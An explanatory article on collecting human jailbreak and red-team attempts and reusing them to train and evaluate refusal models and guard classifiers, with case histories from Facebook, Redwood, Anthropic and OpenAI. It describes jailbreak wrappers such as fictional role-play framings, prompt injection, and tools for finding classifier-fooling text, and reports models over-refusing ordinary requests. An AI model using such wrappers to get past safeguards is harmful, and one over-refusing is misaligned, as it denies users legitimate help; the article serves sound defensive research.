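# Turning human jailbreak attempts into training and evaluation data

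## What a record of a jailbreak attempt contains and how it is reused

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn things from their training text that developers don't want them to share, such as information that helps with crime, so developers train them further to refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who starts from a request the model would refuse and submits a modified version, hoping for an on-topic answer to the original. The attack goal is the forbidden content or action the attacker wants. The wrapper is the framing placed around it, often a role-play or a fictional setting.

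Prompt injection is a related attack in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of its user or developer. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in an email, web page or file that the model reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Usage varies. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack, while the software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objects to classing jailbreaking as prompt injection. The content requested in a jailbreak is usually objectionable in itself, but an injected instruction to forward a file would be ordinary if the user had given it, so a record of an injection has to show who wrote each piece of text.

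Chat logs, forum posts, game transcripts and bug-bounty reports all contain records of jailbreak attempts. Some attempts come from ordinary users and others from red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its failures. Developers keep these records so they can rerun old attacks against a new version of the model and use them as training data. OpenAI describes a cycle of finding new injection attacks against its Atlas browser and shipping fixes quickly, which would be hard to run without a store of past attacks.

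### The parts of a record

Suppose a company runs a homework helper for schools, and a pupil wants free drinks from the vending machine. The pupil asks for help with a short story, then for a scene in which a retired repairman shows his granddaughter how to get cans out without paying, in enough detail to follow along. The model writes a scene in which the repairman boasts and kicks the machine, but it never describes a method. A record of this exchange has six parts.

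| Part | In this record | Why keep it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed ahead of the conversation) | Help with school subjects, stay polite | To rerun the attempt under the same conditions |
| Turns | Two messages from the pupil, in order | To see how the request built up |
| Attack goal | Drinks without paying | To decide whether the request is harmful |
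| Wrapper | A story with a knowledgeable character | To recognise the same framing around other goals |
| Model reply | A scene with no method in it | To judge success |
| Metadata | Date, model version, scrambled user ID | To find copies and to split the data by time or person |

A raw chat log has no field for the goal or the wrapper, so someone has to work them out afterwards. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) avoided some of this guesswork by asking paid crowdworkers to describe their plans before attacking models built by the AI company Anthropic. Each record holds the transcript, that description, the worker's own rating of success from 0 to 4, the type and size of the model, and an anonymous worker number, but the listed fields don't include a system prompt. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) logged the chats of people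 who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consenting to collection. Those logs include timestamps, countries, browser headers and scrambled internet addresses, but have no field for the user's goal.

### Three labels that people confuse

We can ask whether the goal of an exchange is harmful, whether the exchange is an attack attempt, and whether the attempt succeeded. For the vending-machine story, the answers are yes, yes and no. Small changes to the exchange change the answers.

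| Exchange | Harmful goal | Attack attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman scene; the reply contains no method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repairman scene; the reply contains a working method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain question about robbing the machine; the model answers it | Yes | No | No attack to judge, though the model failed to refuse |
| Repairman scene about restocking the machine; the model writes it | No | No | No attack to judge |

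In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled toxicity and jailbreak attempts separately in 10,166 messages to the open-source chatbot Vicuna. They found that 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts. Later users of the data have often wanted a single verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) traces systematic disagreement to merging the labels into "safe" or "unsafe", especially where the model refused a jailbreak attempt. Both verdicts are defensible in those cases because the message was an attack and the reply was harmless.

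A classifier trained to detect toxicity can still miss most jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on six older toxicity datasets combined, and it flagged 5.1% of the jailbreaks in the ToxicChat test data. The same kind of classifier flagged 83.5% when trained on ToxicChat.

It can be hard to decide whether an attack succeeded. Wei and colleagues sort outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and the sprained-ankle story would be unclear, since the model neither refused nor answered. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) separately labels the harmfulness of the prompt, the harmfulness of the reply and the presence of a refusal, so the story would be labeled as a harmful prompt with a harmless reply and no refusal. A program that looks only for refusal phrases would count the story as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports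 that this kind of check gave a 100% success rate for repeated plain requests, while a stricter judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, gave 50%. Human judges also disagree with one another.

### From raw logs to a dataset

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) documents nearly every step of the usual pipeline. Its dataset, built to train and test jailbreak detectors, contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign messages from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on wrappers, and JailbreakHub, an existing collection of posts from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The benign messages came from WildChat.

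Anyone releasing such a collection first has to remove personal data. Zhao and colleagues used name-recognition software together with hand-written rules covering ten or more languages, and scrambled users' IP addresses. They warn that someone could still use the scrambled addresses to link one person's conversations. Ganguli and colleagues deleted every record that matched a pattern for street addresses, phone numbers or identity numbers, even though the model had made up some of the matching details.

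Deduplication comes next, because people copy jailbreaks far more often than they write them. One prompt appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from 211 users, and another appears 2,337 times, from 531 users. Some crowdworkers hired by Ganguli and colleagues also reused one template repeatedly, because they were paid per task. Piet and colleagues cut 3,219 forum posts to 2,674 by comparing source and date. Deduplication removes information about how common each attack is. Piet and colleagues restored some of it for the website's wrappers by drawing ten for each day, with probabilities that depended on the votes.

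Separating the goal from the wrapper makes a record reusable. Piet and colleagues call the wrapper the "exploit" and the goal the "payload". Most of their wrappers had a placeholder or no goal at all, so they gave each of these its own harmful request from existing lists, which kept a detector from doing well by memorising common requests. For a live monitoring system, they used a small language model to separate the two parts, with 95% accuracy. They left out attacks whose goal and wrapper can't be separated, such as a long role-play built around one explicit scene, which limits the dataset to general-purpose wrappers.

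Labelling took the most manual work. All 2,674 posts already carried the label "jailbreak", but only 938 remained after keyword filters, pattern searches and manual reading. Of these, 866 were bare wrappers and 72 were wrappers with a goal attached. The rest included single-purpose role-plays, harmful requests with no wrapper, harmless prompts and instructions for using a prompt. The original collectors had not designed the data for training detectors, so much of the discrepancy comes from this difference in purpose and only part from label noise (wrong or inconsistent labels). Both would have harmed a detector trained on the old labels. Models can do some of the labelling. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 assign labels and compared 500 of them with the majority vote of human annotators. They agreed on 92% of items for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful replies.

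A classifier also needs benign examples, but ordinary chat contains some jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues generated a reply to each WildChat message, read the 1,200 messages whose replies a toxicity filter had flagged, and found 54 jailbreaks among them. Ordinary chat also contains few innocent requests that resemble attacks, so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat every story with a knowing old repairman as suspect. This leads to over-refusal, which means blocking a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Rao and colleagues deliberately created harmless look-alikes, and their training set includes 15,750 harmless prompts in attack-style wrappers and 15,778 harmful ones.

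The last step divides the records into a training set and a test set. A random split is usually unfair because records that share a wrapper can end up in both sets. If five records share a wrapper and a coin toss assigns each one, a record in the test set has a 15 in 16 chance of sharing its wrapper with at least one training record. With hundreds of copies, this is practically certain. The classifier can then score well by recognising wording it has already seen, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new wrapper. This overlap between test and training material, which inflates the score, is called contamination. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) measured this overlap in photographs of discarded data-center hardware. Under a random split, 75% of test images had a near-copy in training, and none did when the split kept near-copies together.

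Jailbreak data is especially prone to this problem because the same wrapper produces a different text for each goal. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks in the dataset that Piet and colleagues built come from 76 wrappers, or roughly 40 records per wrapper, each with its own goal. A random split would put nearly all of the common wrappers on both sides, and a search for identical texts would not detect the overlap. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) relies on such an exact-match check for its random split of nine jailbreak collections. It also includes a harder test, with four collections for training and five others for testing. Lin and colleagues split ToxicChat randomly into halves, so their 83.5% may partly reflect wrappers that appear in both halves.

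Better train-test splits keep related records on the same side. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a test of AI tutors, assigns each family of similar questions to one side. Jailbreak attempts can be split the same way, by keeping all those that share a wrapper together. Piet and colleagues instead split by time, training on the first month and testing on the following nine. Old wrappers recur in later months, so the test data still contains copies, but a deployed detector would receive those copies too.

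### Three uses

Refusal training means fine-tuning a model (continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) so that it declines harmful requests, including those wrapped in a jailbreak. Records of jailbreak attempts are used in three forms, including demonstrations and preference comparisons. In a demonstration, the developer pairs the recorded attack with the reply the model should have given and trains the model to produce it. A preference comparison consists of two replies to the same message and a choice between them. Ganguli and colleagues showed the attacker two replies at every turn and asked which was more harmful. They used those choices to train a preference model, a second model that gives lower scores to more harmful replies.

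In reinforcement learning, the main model writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards replies that score higher. Because the model writes new replies, the developer needs only the recorded attack and a scorer, not the recorded reply. A scorer that judges only harmlessness can reward a model for refusing everything, so Ganguli and colleagues trained theirs on judgements of helpfulness as well. Developers also build training sets for prompt injection, where the desired behaviour is to carry on with the user's task. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced one that trains models to prioritise the most trusted instructions.

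A guard classifier flags harmful inputs or outputs without changing the main model. It is either a separate model or a probe on the main model's activations (its internal signals). A classifier that screens inputs can learn from the message and the attempt label alone, so even a forum post that omits the model's reply is usable. The main advantage is speed. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that its safety training often trails the latest jailbreaks by months, while a small classifier can be retrained every week.

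The remaining use is the benchmark, a fixed set of attacks or attack goals that researchers run against many models, with a judge marking the results. Replay means sending a recorded attack unchanged to a model, often one the attack was not written for. A record that has been used for training is no longer a clean test, so using records for training leaves fewer for benchmarks.

### Success rates, recall and false alarms

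The usual benchmark score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks judged successful. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of attempts, goals or submissions. For example, if attackers make 50 attempts at each of ten goals and succeed 20 times across four of them, the ASR is 4% by attempts (20 of 500) and 40% by goals (four of ten). If they submit only their 25 most promising attempts, including all 20 successes, the ASR by submissions is 80%.

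In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found published comparisons of jailbreak methods that allowed different numbers of tries per goal. In one, a method that succeeded on 89% of goals was scored on the best of up to 392 sampled replies per goal, while the rival method, which succeeded on 31%, had only one reply per goal. Retries alone can produce a gap of that kind. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

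Evaluating a guard classifier requires two other numbers: recall, the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of benign messages it flags by mistake. Neither depends on how common attacks are, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out for prompt-injection detectors, but their practical consequences depend heavily on it. For example, a service might receive 100,000 messages, 100 of them attacks, and use a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

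| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are real, so the classifier's precision is 8.7%. Raising recall to 100% would barely change precision, because the false alarms come from benign inputs, which are the vast majority. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to nearly 49%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through almost the same case, with 90% recall, and gets precisions of 8.3% and 47.4%. Piet and colleagues accordingly report how many attacks their detector catches at a false-positive rate of 0.1% as well as at 1%.

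Real detectors can do worse than the hypothetical one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of cases and the threshold set to catch about 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign cases and 38.7% of deliberately difficult benign cases that resembled attacks. Testing only on these look-alikes can therefore overstate the false-positive rate in everyday traffic, while testing only on easy chat can hide how often the detector flags harder benign cases.

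A test set with a high share of jailbreaks can also make a classifier look more precise than it is in service. The harder test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* is 97% jailbreaks. On a set with that mix, the classifier from the worked example would have a precision of 99.97%, even though more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong in service at the same recall and false-positive rate.

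## 2019 to 2022: retraining safety filters on the messages that fooled them

Researchers were attacking safety systems, labelling the attacks and retraining on them before ChatGPT existed. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied this cycle at Facebook AI Research to a classifier that detects offensive messages. The paper takes its name from an exercise in writing secure software. The attackers were trying to fool a filter rather than a model trained to refuse, so they were not writing jailbreaks in today's sense, but the collection method and the problems with measuring it are much the same.

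### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

The starting classifier was BERT, a small language model from 2018, fine-tuned on Wikipedia discussion comments. Crowdworkers had to write messages that they considered offensive and that the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant anything they wouldn't send in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. A worker could earn up to five points and had two tries at each point, so a failed first try gave some feedback on what the classifier caught. Once the team had 1,000 offensive messages from a round, it retrained the classifier on them and the older data. Workers in the next round had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one.

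After three rounds the team had 3,000 attack messages. For comparison, it collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. It then added nine safe messages for every offensive one. The safe messages came from a dataset of small talk, and two workers checked each one.

The attackers rarely used profanity. It appeared in 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round attacks, compared with 18.2% of the comparison messages. In a blind reading of 100 messages of each kind, 23% of first-round attacks used negation, compared with 12% of comparison messages, and 19% used figurative language, compared with 11%.

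Attacking also got harder. The share of submitted messages that passed as safe fell from 74.3% in the first round to 31.1% in the second and 18.3% in the third, and the average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then 1.6. The requirement to fool two classifiers explains almost none of this decline, because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original.

The table gives F1 scores for the original classifier and the two final ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

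| Test set | Original classifier | Retrained on comparison messages | Retrained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Comparison messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attack messages, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored 0 because the test set contains only attacks that had already fooled it, so the difference between 0 and 67.6 in the bottom row doesn't measure improvement. The gap between 41.8 and 67.6 is more informative, but it still overstates the attack-trained classifier's advantage, because its training and test messages came from the same three rounds. In a stricter comparison, a classifier trained only on first-round attacks scored 32.1 on third-round attacks, while the one trained on all 3,000 comparison messages scored 13.7. Training on first-round attacks therefore helped somewhat against later ones, though 32.1 is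 a poor score.

Retraining on attacks also produced more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. This may be partly because the safe messages added to the attacks were all small talk, and none resembled harmful messages.

In a fourth round, workers instead saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with an offensive reply. In one example, a person says they love to read, and the reply is "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context. The average score went back up to 2.89, even though the workers faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. A new classifier trained on these replies scored 66.4 when given the conversation and 59.0 without it.

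### Conversations written to provoke a chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers attack the chatbot itself. The workers held 14-turn conversations in which they tried to provoke an offensive reply while sounding natural. They marked each reply as safe or unsafe and guessed what share of people would find it unsafe, and three other workers later checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, shares its name with the 2021 conference paper on it and contains 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those.

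The instructions strongly affected what the workers wrote. Many began by swearing at the chatbot, but existing filters already caught those messages. When new instructions suggested open questions about sensitive topics, the chatbots gave more unsafe replies and the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages. Workers were also more successful later in a conversation and after repeating the task, so a log of short, one-off attempts may understate what a persistent attacker can do.

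Xu and colleagues used classifiers to screen both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If a classifier flagged either, the chatbot switched to a randomly chosen topic. To test the system, they replayed 180 recorded attack conversations and asked people to judge the next reply. They also counted how often the chatbot changed the subject in ordinary conversation, as a rough measure of false alarms.

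| Filter on the chatbot | Safe replies under attack | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| New small classifier, without the attack conversations | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| New large classifier, without the attack conversations | 83.9% | 0.3% |
| New large classifier, with the attack conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |

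The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because the classifiers are the same size and interrupted ordinary chat equally often. Training on the attack conversations raised the share of safe replies by about ten percentage points. However, the test replayed recorded conversations, so the attackers couldn't respond to the new replies, and those conversations came from the same collection exercise as the training data.

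Resistance to one kind of attack carried over only partly to the other. A large classifier trained on the 2019 attacks scored an F1 of 85.9 on held-out attacks of that kind, but only 60.7 on the chatbot conversations. Adding the conversations to its training data raised its score on them to 80.8 and slightly lowered its score on the 2019 attacks, to 83.9. Most of the gain remained (78.3) when the classifier received single messages without the preceding conversation, so the attacks mattered more than the context.

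The same paper describes an early method similar to refusal training. Wherever a classifier flagged a message or its reply in the chatbot's training data, Xu and colleagues replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then fine-tuned the chatbot on these examples, and it gave safe replies to 75.6% of the attacks without a filter. Using the same classifier as a filter worked better, with safe replies to 87.2% of the attacks.

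### How long it takes to find a failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) timed people to measure how hard it is to find a new attack, which scores on recorded attacks don't show. Their system at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. Letting one through counted as a failure. They chose injuries because people without special training can usually recognise one.

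The classifier began with 166,210 labelled snippets, drawn mostly from fan fiction. Contractors then hand-wrote snippets that described an injury but got a low injury score. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples.

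The team then compared the average time a contractor needed to find one failure, with and without the tool. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before retraining | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time in both cases. At these rates, a contractor working by hand for eight hours would find about 11 failures in the retrained classifier, down from 24. The tool offset most of this improvement. Contractors using it could expect to break the retrained classifier in under half an hour, only six minutes longer than it took to break the original by hand.

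Retraining hardly changed performance on ordinary snippets. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a fresh set of 100,033, and both rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Blocking a quarter of legitimate requests would make a chatbot close to useless, but the rate was tolerable here because the system could write another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones.

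The remaining failures were also harder to label. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary snippets and on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Contractors facing a stronger classifier tended to submit borderline cases, such as a character who turns out to have died earlier. Some of the extra robustness may therefore reflect a shift towards cases that people find ambiguous. Ziegler and colleagues could still find more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves, partly because they searched differently. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a retrospective published the same year, Redwood explained that it had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as it could tell, but it did not succeed.

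### When attack data helps and when it hurts

Researchers in other areas of language processing were asking whether data collected this way makes models better in general. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran the most careful test in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either while trying to fool a model or without a model. All workers received the same base pay, but those with a model could double their pay if all five of their questions fooled it. The team then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

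Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. On three of these tests, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave exactly correct answers about 6 to 10 percentage points more often when trained on adversarial questions than on ordinary ones. But BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions, and by more than 10 points on six of them. One of the exceptions was DROP, whose creators had also collected it adversarially.

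The bonus helps explain this. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people, so workers trying to fool it learned to avoid them. Of 1,130 held-out ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of 1,130 held-out questions that had fooled BERT. A model trained on questions that fooled BERT therefore gets much less practice with dates. This weakness hardly shows on a test written by people with the same incentives, because they avoid dates too, but it does show when ordinary users ask about dates. A safety filter trained only on attacks that avoid swearing could develop a similar weakness.

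Mixing in ordinary data reduces the problem. Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data did as well as ordinary data on more of the outside datasets when they added each to the original training set. In the injury study, adversarial examples made up only about 11% of the final training set, which may be why performance on ordinary data held steady. Failed attacks are also worth keeping. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, a random sample of everything the adversarial group wrote usually made better training data than the same number of questions that had fooled the model.

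Another possible remedy is to run more rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a paragraph. One group of workers wrote statements with no model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers relabelled each statement, and the researchers discarded those without strong agreement. The final test used about 1,000 statements that researchers wrote without trying to fool any model.

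For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. By round 20 the order had reversed, and models trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary data. Attacks on the fixed model gave results in between. Workers can keep using a trick that works on a fixed model, but retraining pushes them to find new ones, and the statements written against the updated model were the most varied. Each of these also cost about twice as much as an ordinary statement.

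However, the improvement after twenty rounds did not clearly extend beyond the ten paragraphs that all the statements, in training and in the final test, were about. On two outside datasets, Wallace and colleagues found that none of the three kinds of data gave a clear advantage, even over the model they had started with.

All of these results come from old models. The classifiers had at most a few hundred million parameters and the main chatbot had 2.7 billion, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform. Later work still supports the finding that a filter needs examples of the kind of attack it will face, as the ToxicChat results showed for jailbreaks in 2023. Anthropic used the same collection method for its 2022 red-team archive, which came from crowdworkers in open conversation with a model. More recent self-play training replaces the human attacker with a model.

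## 2022: Anthropic's public red-team archive and disagreement over its labels

In August 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 records of people trying to make its language models say harmful things. The archive had nearly seven times as many conversations as Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which was already public. As far as Ganguli and colleagues knew, it was also the only public collection with attacks on a model trained with reinforcement learning to be safe.

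### The attackers and the models

The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and their pay totaled at least $60,000. Ganguli and colleagues asked them to "make the AI behave badly", avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. They offered a few example topics but deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Attackers saw two replies at every turn, so they had two chances to get a bad one.

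The workers didn't know which of four types of model they were attacking. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Model type | How it produced replies | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A general language model, shown one example conversation | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same model, shown 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies and a preference model picked the two least harmful | 3,981 |
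| Reinforcement learning | The prompted model, after training to score well with the preference model | 7,871 |

The archive contains 17,739 attacks on the largest prompted model, 46% of the total, because the team needed comparisons from that model to train the preference model. An average over the whole archive therefore mostly describes models with little safety training.

About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at it than others. The main results held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's ability. The imbalance still matters when training a classifier on the archive, but researchers can use the anonymous worker numbers to keep each person's attacks entirely in either the training set or the test set.

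Anthropic's staff got harmful replies by asking the reinforcement-learning model to play a malevolent character, but the released data contains no attacks of that kind. No worker asked for malicious code, either. A classifier trained only on this archive would have had no examples of role-play, now a common way to frame harmful requests.

### Two measures of success

About 35% of attempts succeeded by the attackers' own ratings. The archive also includes an automatic harmlessness score for each conversation. The preference model scored each of the assistant's replies in light of the conversation so far, with lower scores meaning more harmful replies, and the team recorded the lowest score. Scores tended to fall as the attackers' ratings rose, but they varied widely among conversations with the same rating.

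On both measures, rejection sampling resisted attacks best, often by giving evasive answers, and the prompted model did no better than the plain one. Larger reinforcement-learning models were harder to attack according to the automatic score, but the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The automatic score is weaker evidence here because it comes from the same preference model that picked the replies in rejection sampling and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, so good scores for those two types are partly a result of how they were built.

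The human ratings are more independent, but people often disagreed about them. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 conversations, half of them with the largest prompted model and half with the largest reinforcement-learning model. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose three reviewers mark ten conversations as successful attacks or failures. They are unanimous on six and split two to one on the other four. All pairs of reviewers agree on a unanimous conversation, and one pair in three agrees on a split one, so average agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × ⅓) / 10, or 73%. If half of all the votes are "success", two votes drawn at random match 50% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

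(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.47

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The same 73% agreement can give a much lower kappa when successes are rare. If the six unanimous verdicts are all "failure" and each split verdict has one "success" vote, only 4 of the 30 votes are "success". Random votes at that rate would match 77% of the time, so kappa falls to −0.15.

For the archive, Fleiss's kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. The figure is low partly because the measure counts ratings of 3 and 4 as a full disagreement, the same as ratings of 0 and 4. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the team merged ratings of 3 and 4 into "success" and the rest into "failure", and to 0.55 when it also excluded the attacker's rating. If the reviewers called about 35% of attacks successful, as the attackers did, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two reviewers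 agreed on about 80% of conversations. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because few crowdworkers can tell whether instructions for making a weapon or a drug would work.

### Training on the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic turned red-team conversations into training data.

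1. Workers chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and the team treated the other reply as the better one. It dropped pairs for which a worker had expressed only the weakest preference. The first batch contained 42,000 red-team comparisons, plus 44,000 from ordinary requests in which workers chose the more helpful reply.
2. The team trained a preference model to give each reply a score, r, that predicts these choices. The probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%.
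3. The team used these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for drifting from the main model's original behaviour. The prompts were 137,000 from the workers' conversations and 369,000 that a language model had generated.

The labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. That sample mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues suspect it was unusually hard. The preference model still learned something general about harm, since it gave lower scores to chatbot replies that people had marked as harmful in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Crowdworkers also found the finished assistant much less harmful than one trained only to be helpful.

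Some earlier versions over-refused, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a flat refusal scores very well on red-team prompts and is easier to learn than a helpful answer. The collection method made this worse. Because workers always continued from the more harmful reply, conversations deteriorated, and the data had few examples of a good reply after the first turn. A model could learn what to avoid, but not how to explain its objection or talk someone out of a plan.

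The team reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It also recommended that workers choose the best reply instead of the worst, though in early trials some found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while rewarding harmless ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) instead starts with a model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, then uses AI feedback in place of human labels to make it harmless.

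### OpenAI's filter and the search for rare messages

OpenAI was meanwhile training a filter on messages from its own service. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content. It was built to detect harmful content rather than jailbreak attempts, but relevant messages were rare, a problem that also affects jailbreak collections. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

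The team drew a large random sample of production messages, masked personal information and scored the messages with the latest classifier. It then chose some messages for labelling at random, some because they scored high in a harmful category, and some because they scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The random messages helped keep the data representative of ordinary traffic. In a test of this method, about 40% of the selected messages were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a purely random selection. After three rounds of about 2,000 labels each, the classifier trained on the targeted selection did better in every category than the one trained on the random selection.

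The rarity of harmful messages also complicates quality checks. Nearly 97% of random messages were safe, so a labeller who marked everything as safe would be almost 97% accurate. For each category, Markov and colleagues instead audited ten messages that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier considered probably harmful, and calculated F1 against the auditor's verdicts. They also split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to check the other half's labels. If an audit found more than 30% of the flagged labels wrong, labellers redid all of them.

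A classifier can learn misleading shortcuts even when its training labels are correct. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier learned to flag the phrase on its own. To find such shortcuts, the team deleted words from flagged messages until the score dropped, which revealed the pieces of text the classifier relied on. About 97% of these pieces were unsafe. The rest included punctuation, fragments of misspelled insults and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised.

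One remedy was to write contrasting examples from a template. "[Subject] is selfish" is hateful when the subject is an ethnic group and harmless when the subject is a blanket, so the classifier has to use the subject and the insult together. The table shows performance on production messages, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
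|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| With 69,000 curated synthetic examples added | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| With 60,000 labelled production messages also added | 0.843 | 0.621 |

The synthetic examples helped, but the real messages helped far more. In another experiment, adding a large amount of synthetic text without checking its labels made the classifier worse.

### Careless raters and sincere disagreement

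OpenAI wrote detailed definitions for its labellers and held regular sessions to settle borderline cases, so a label that broke the rules was an error. Anthropic let workers use their own idea of harm, so two careful people could disagree without either being wrong. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, makes the same distinction, arguing that a single label suits guidelines that prescribe one interpretation but defeats the purpose of a dataset meant to capture a range of opinion.

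Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied that range in *DICES Dataset* by having 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters who showed signs of careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These are better signs of carelessness than disagreement with the majority, because removing raters who disagree would also exclude careful people with unusual views.

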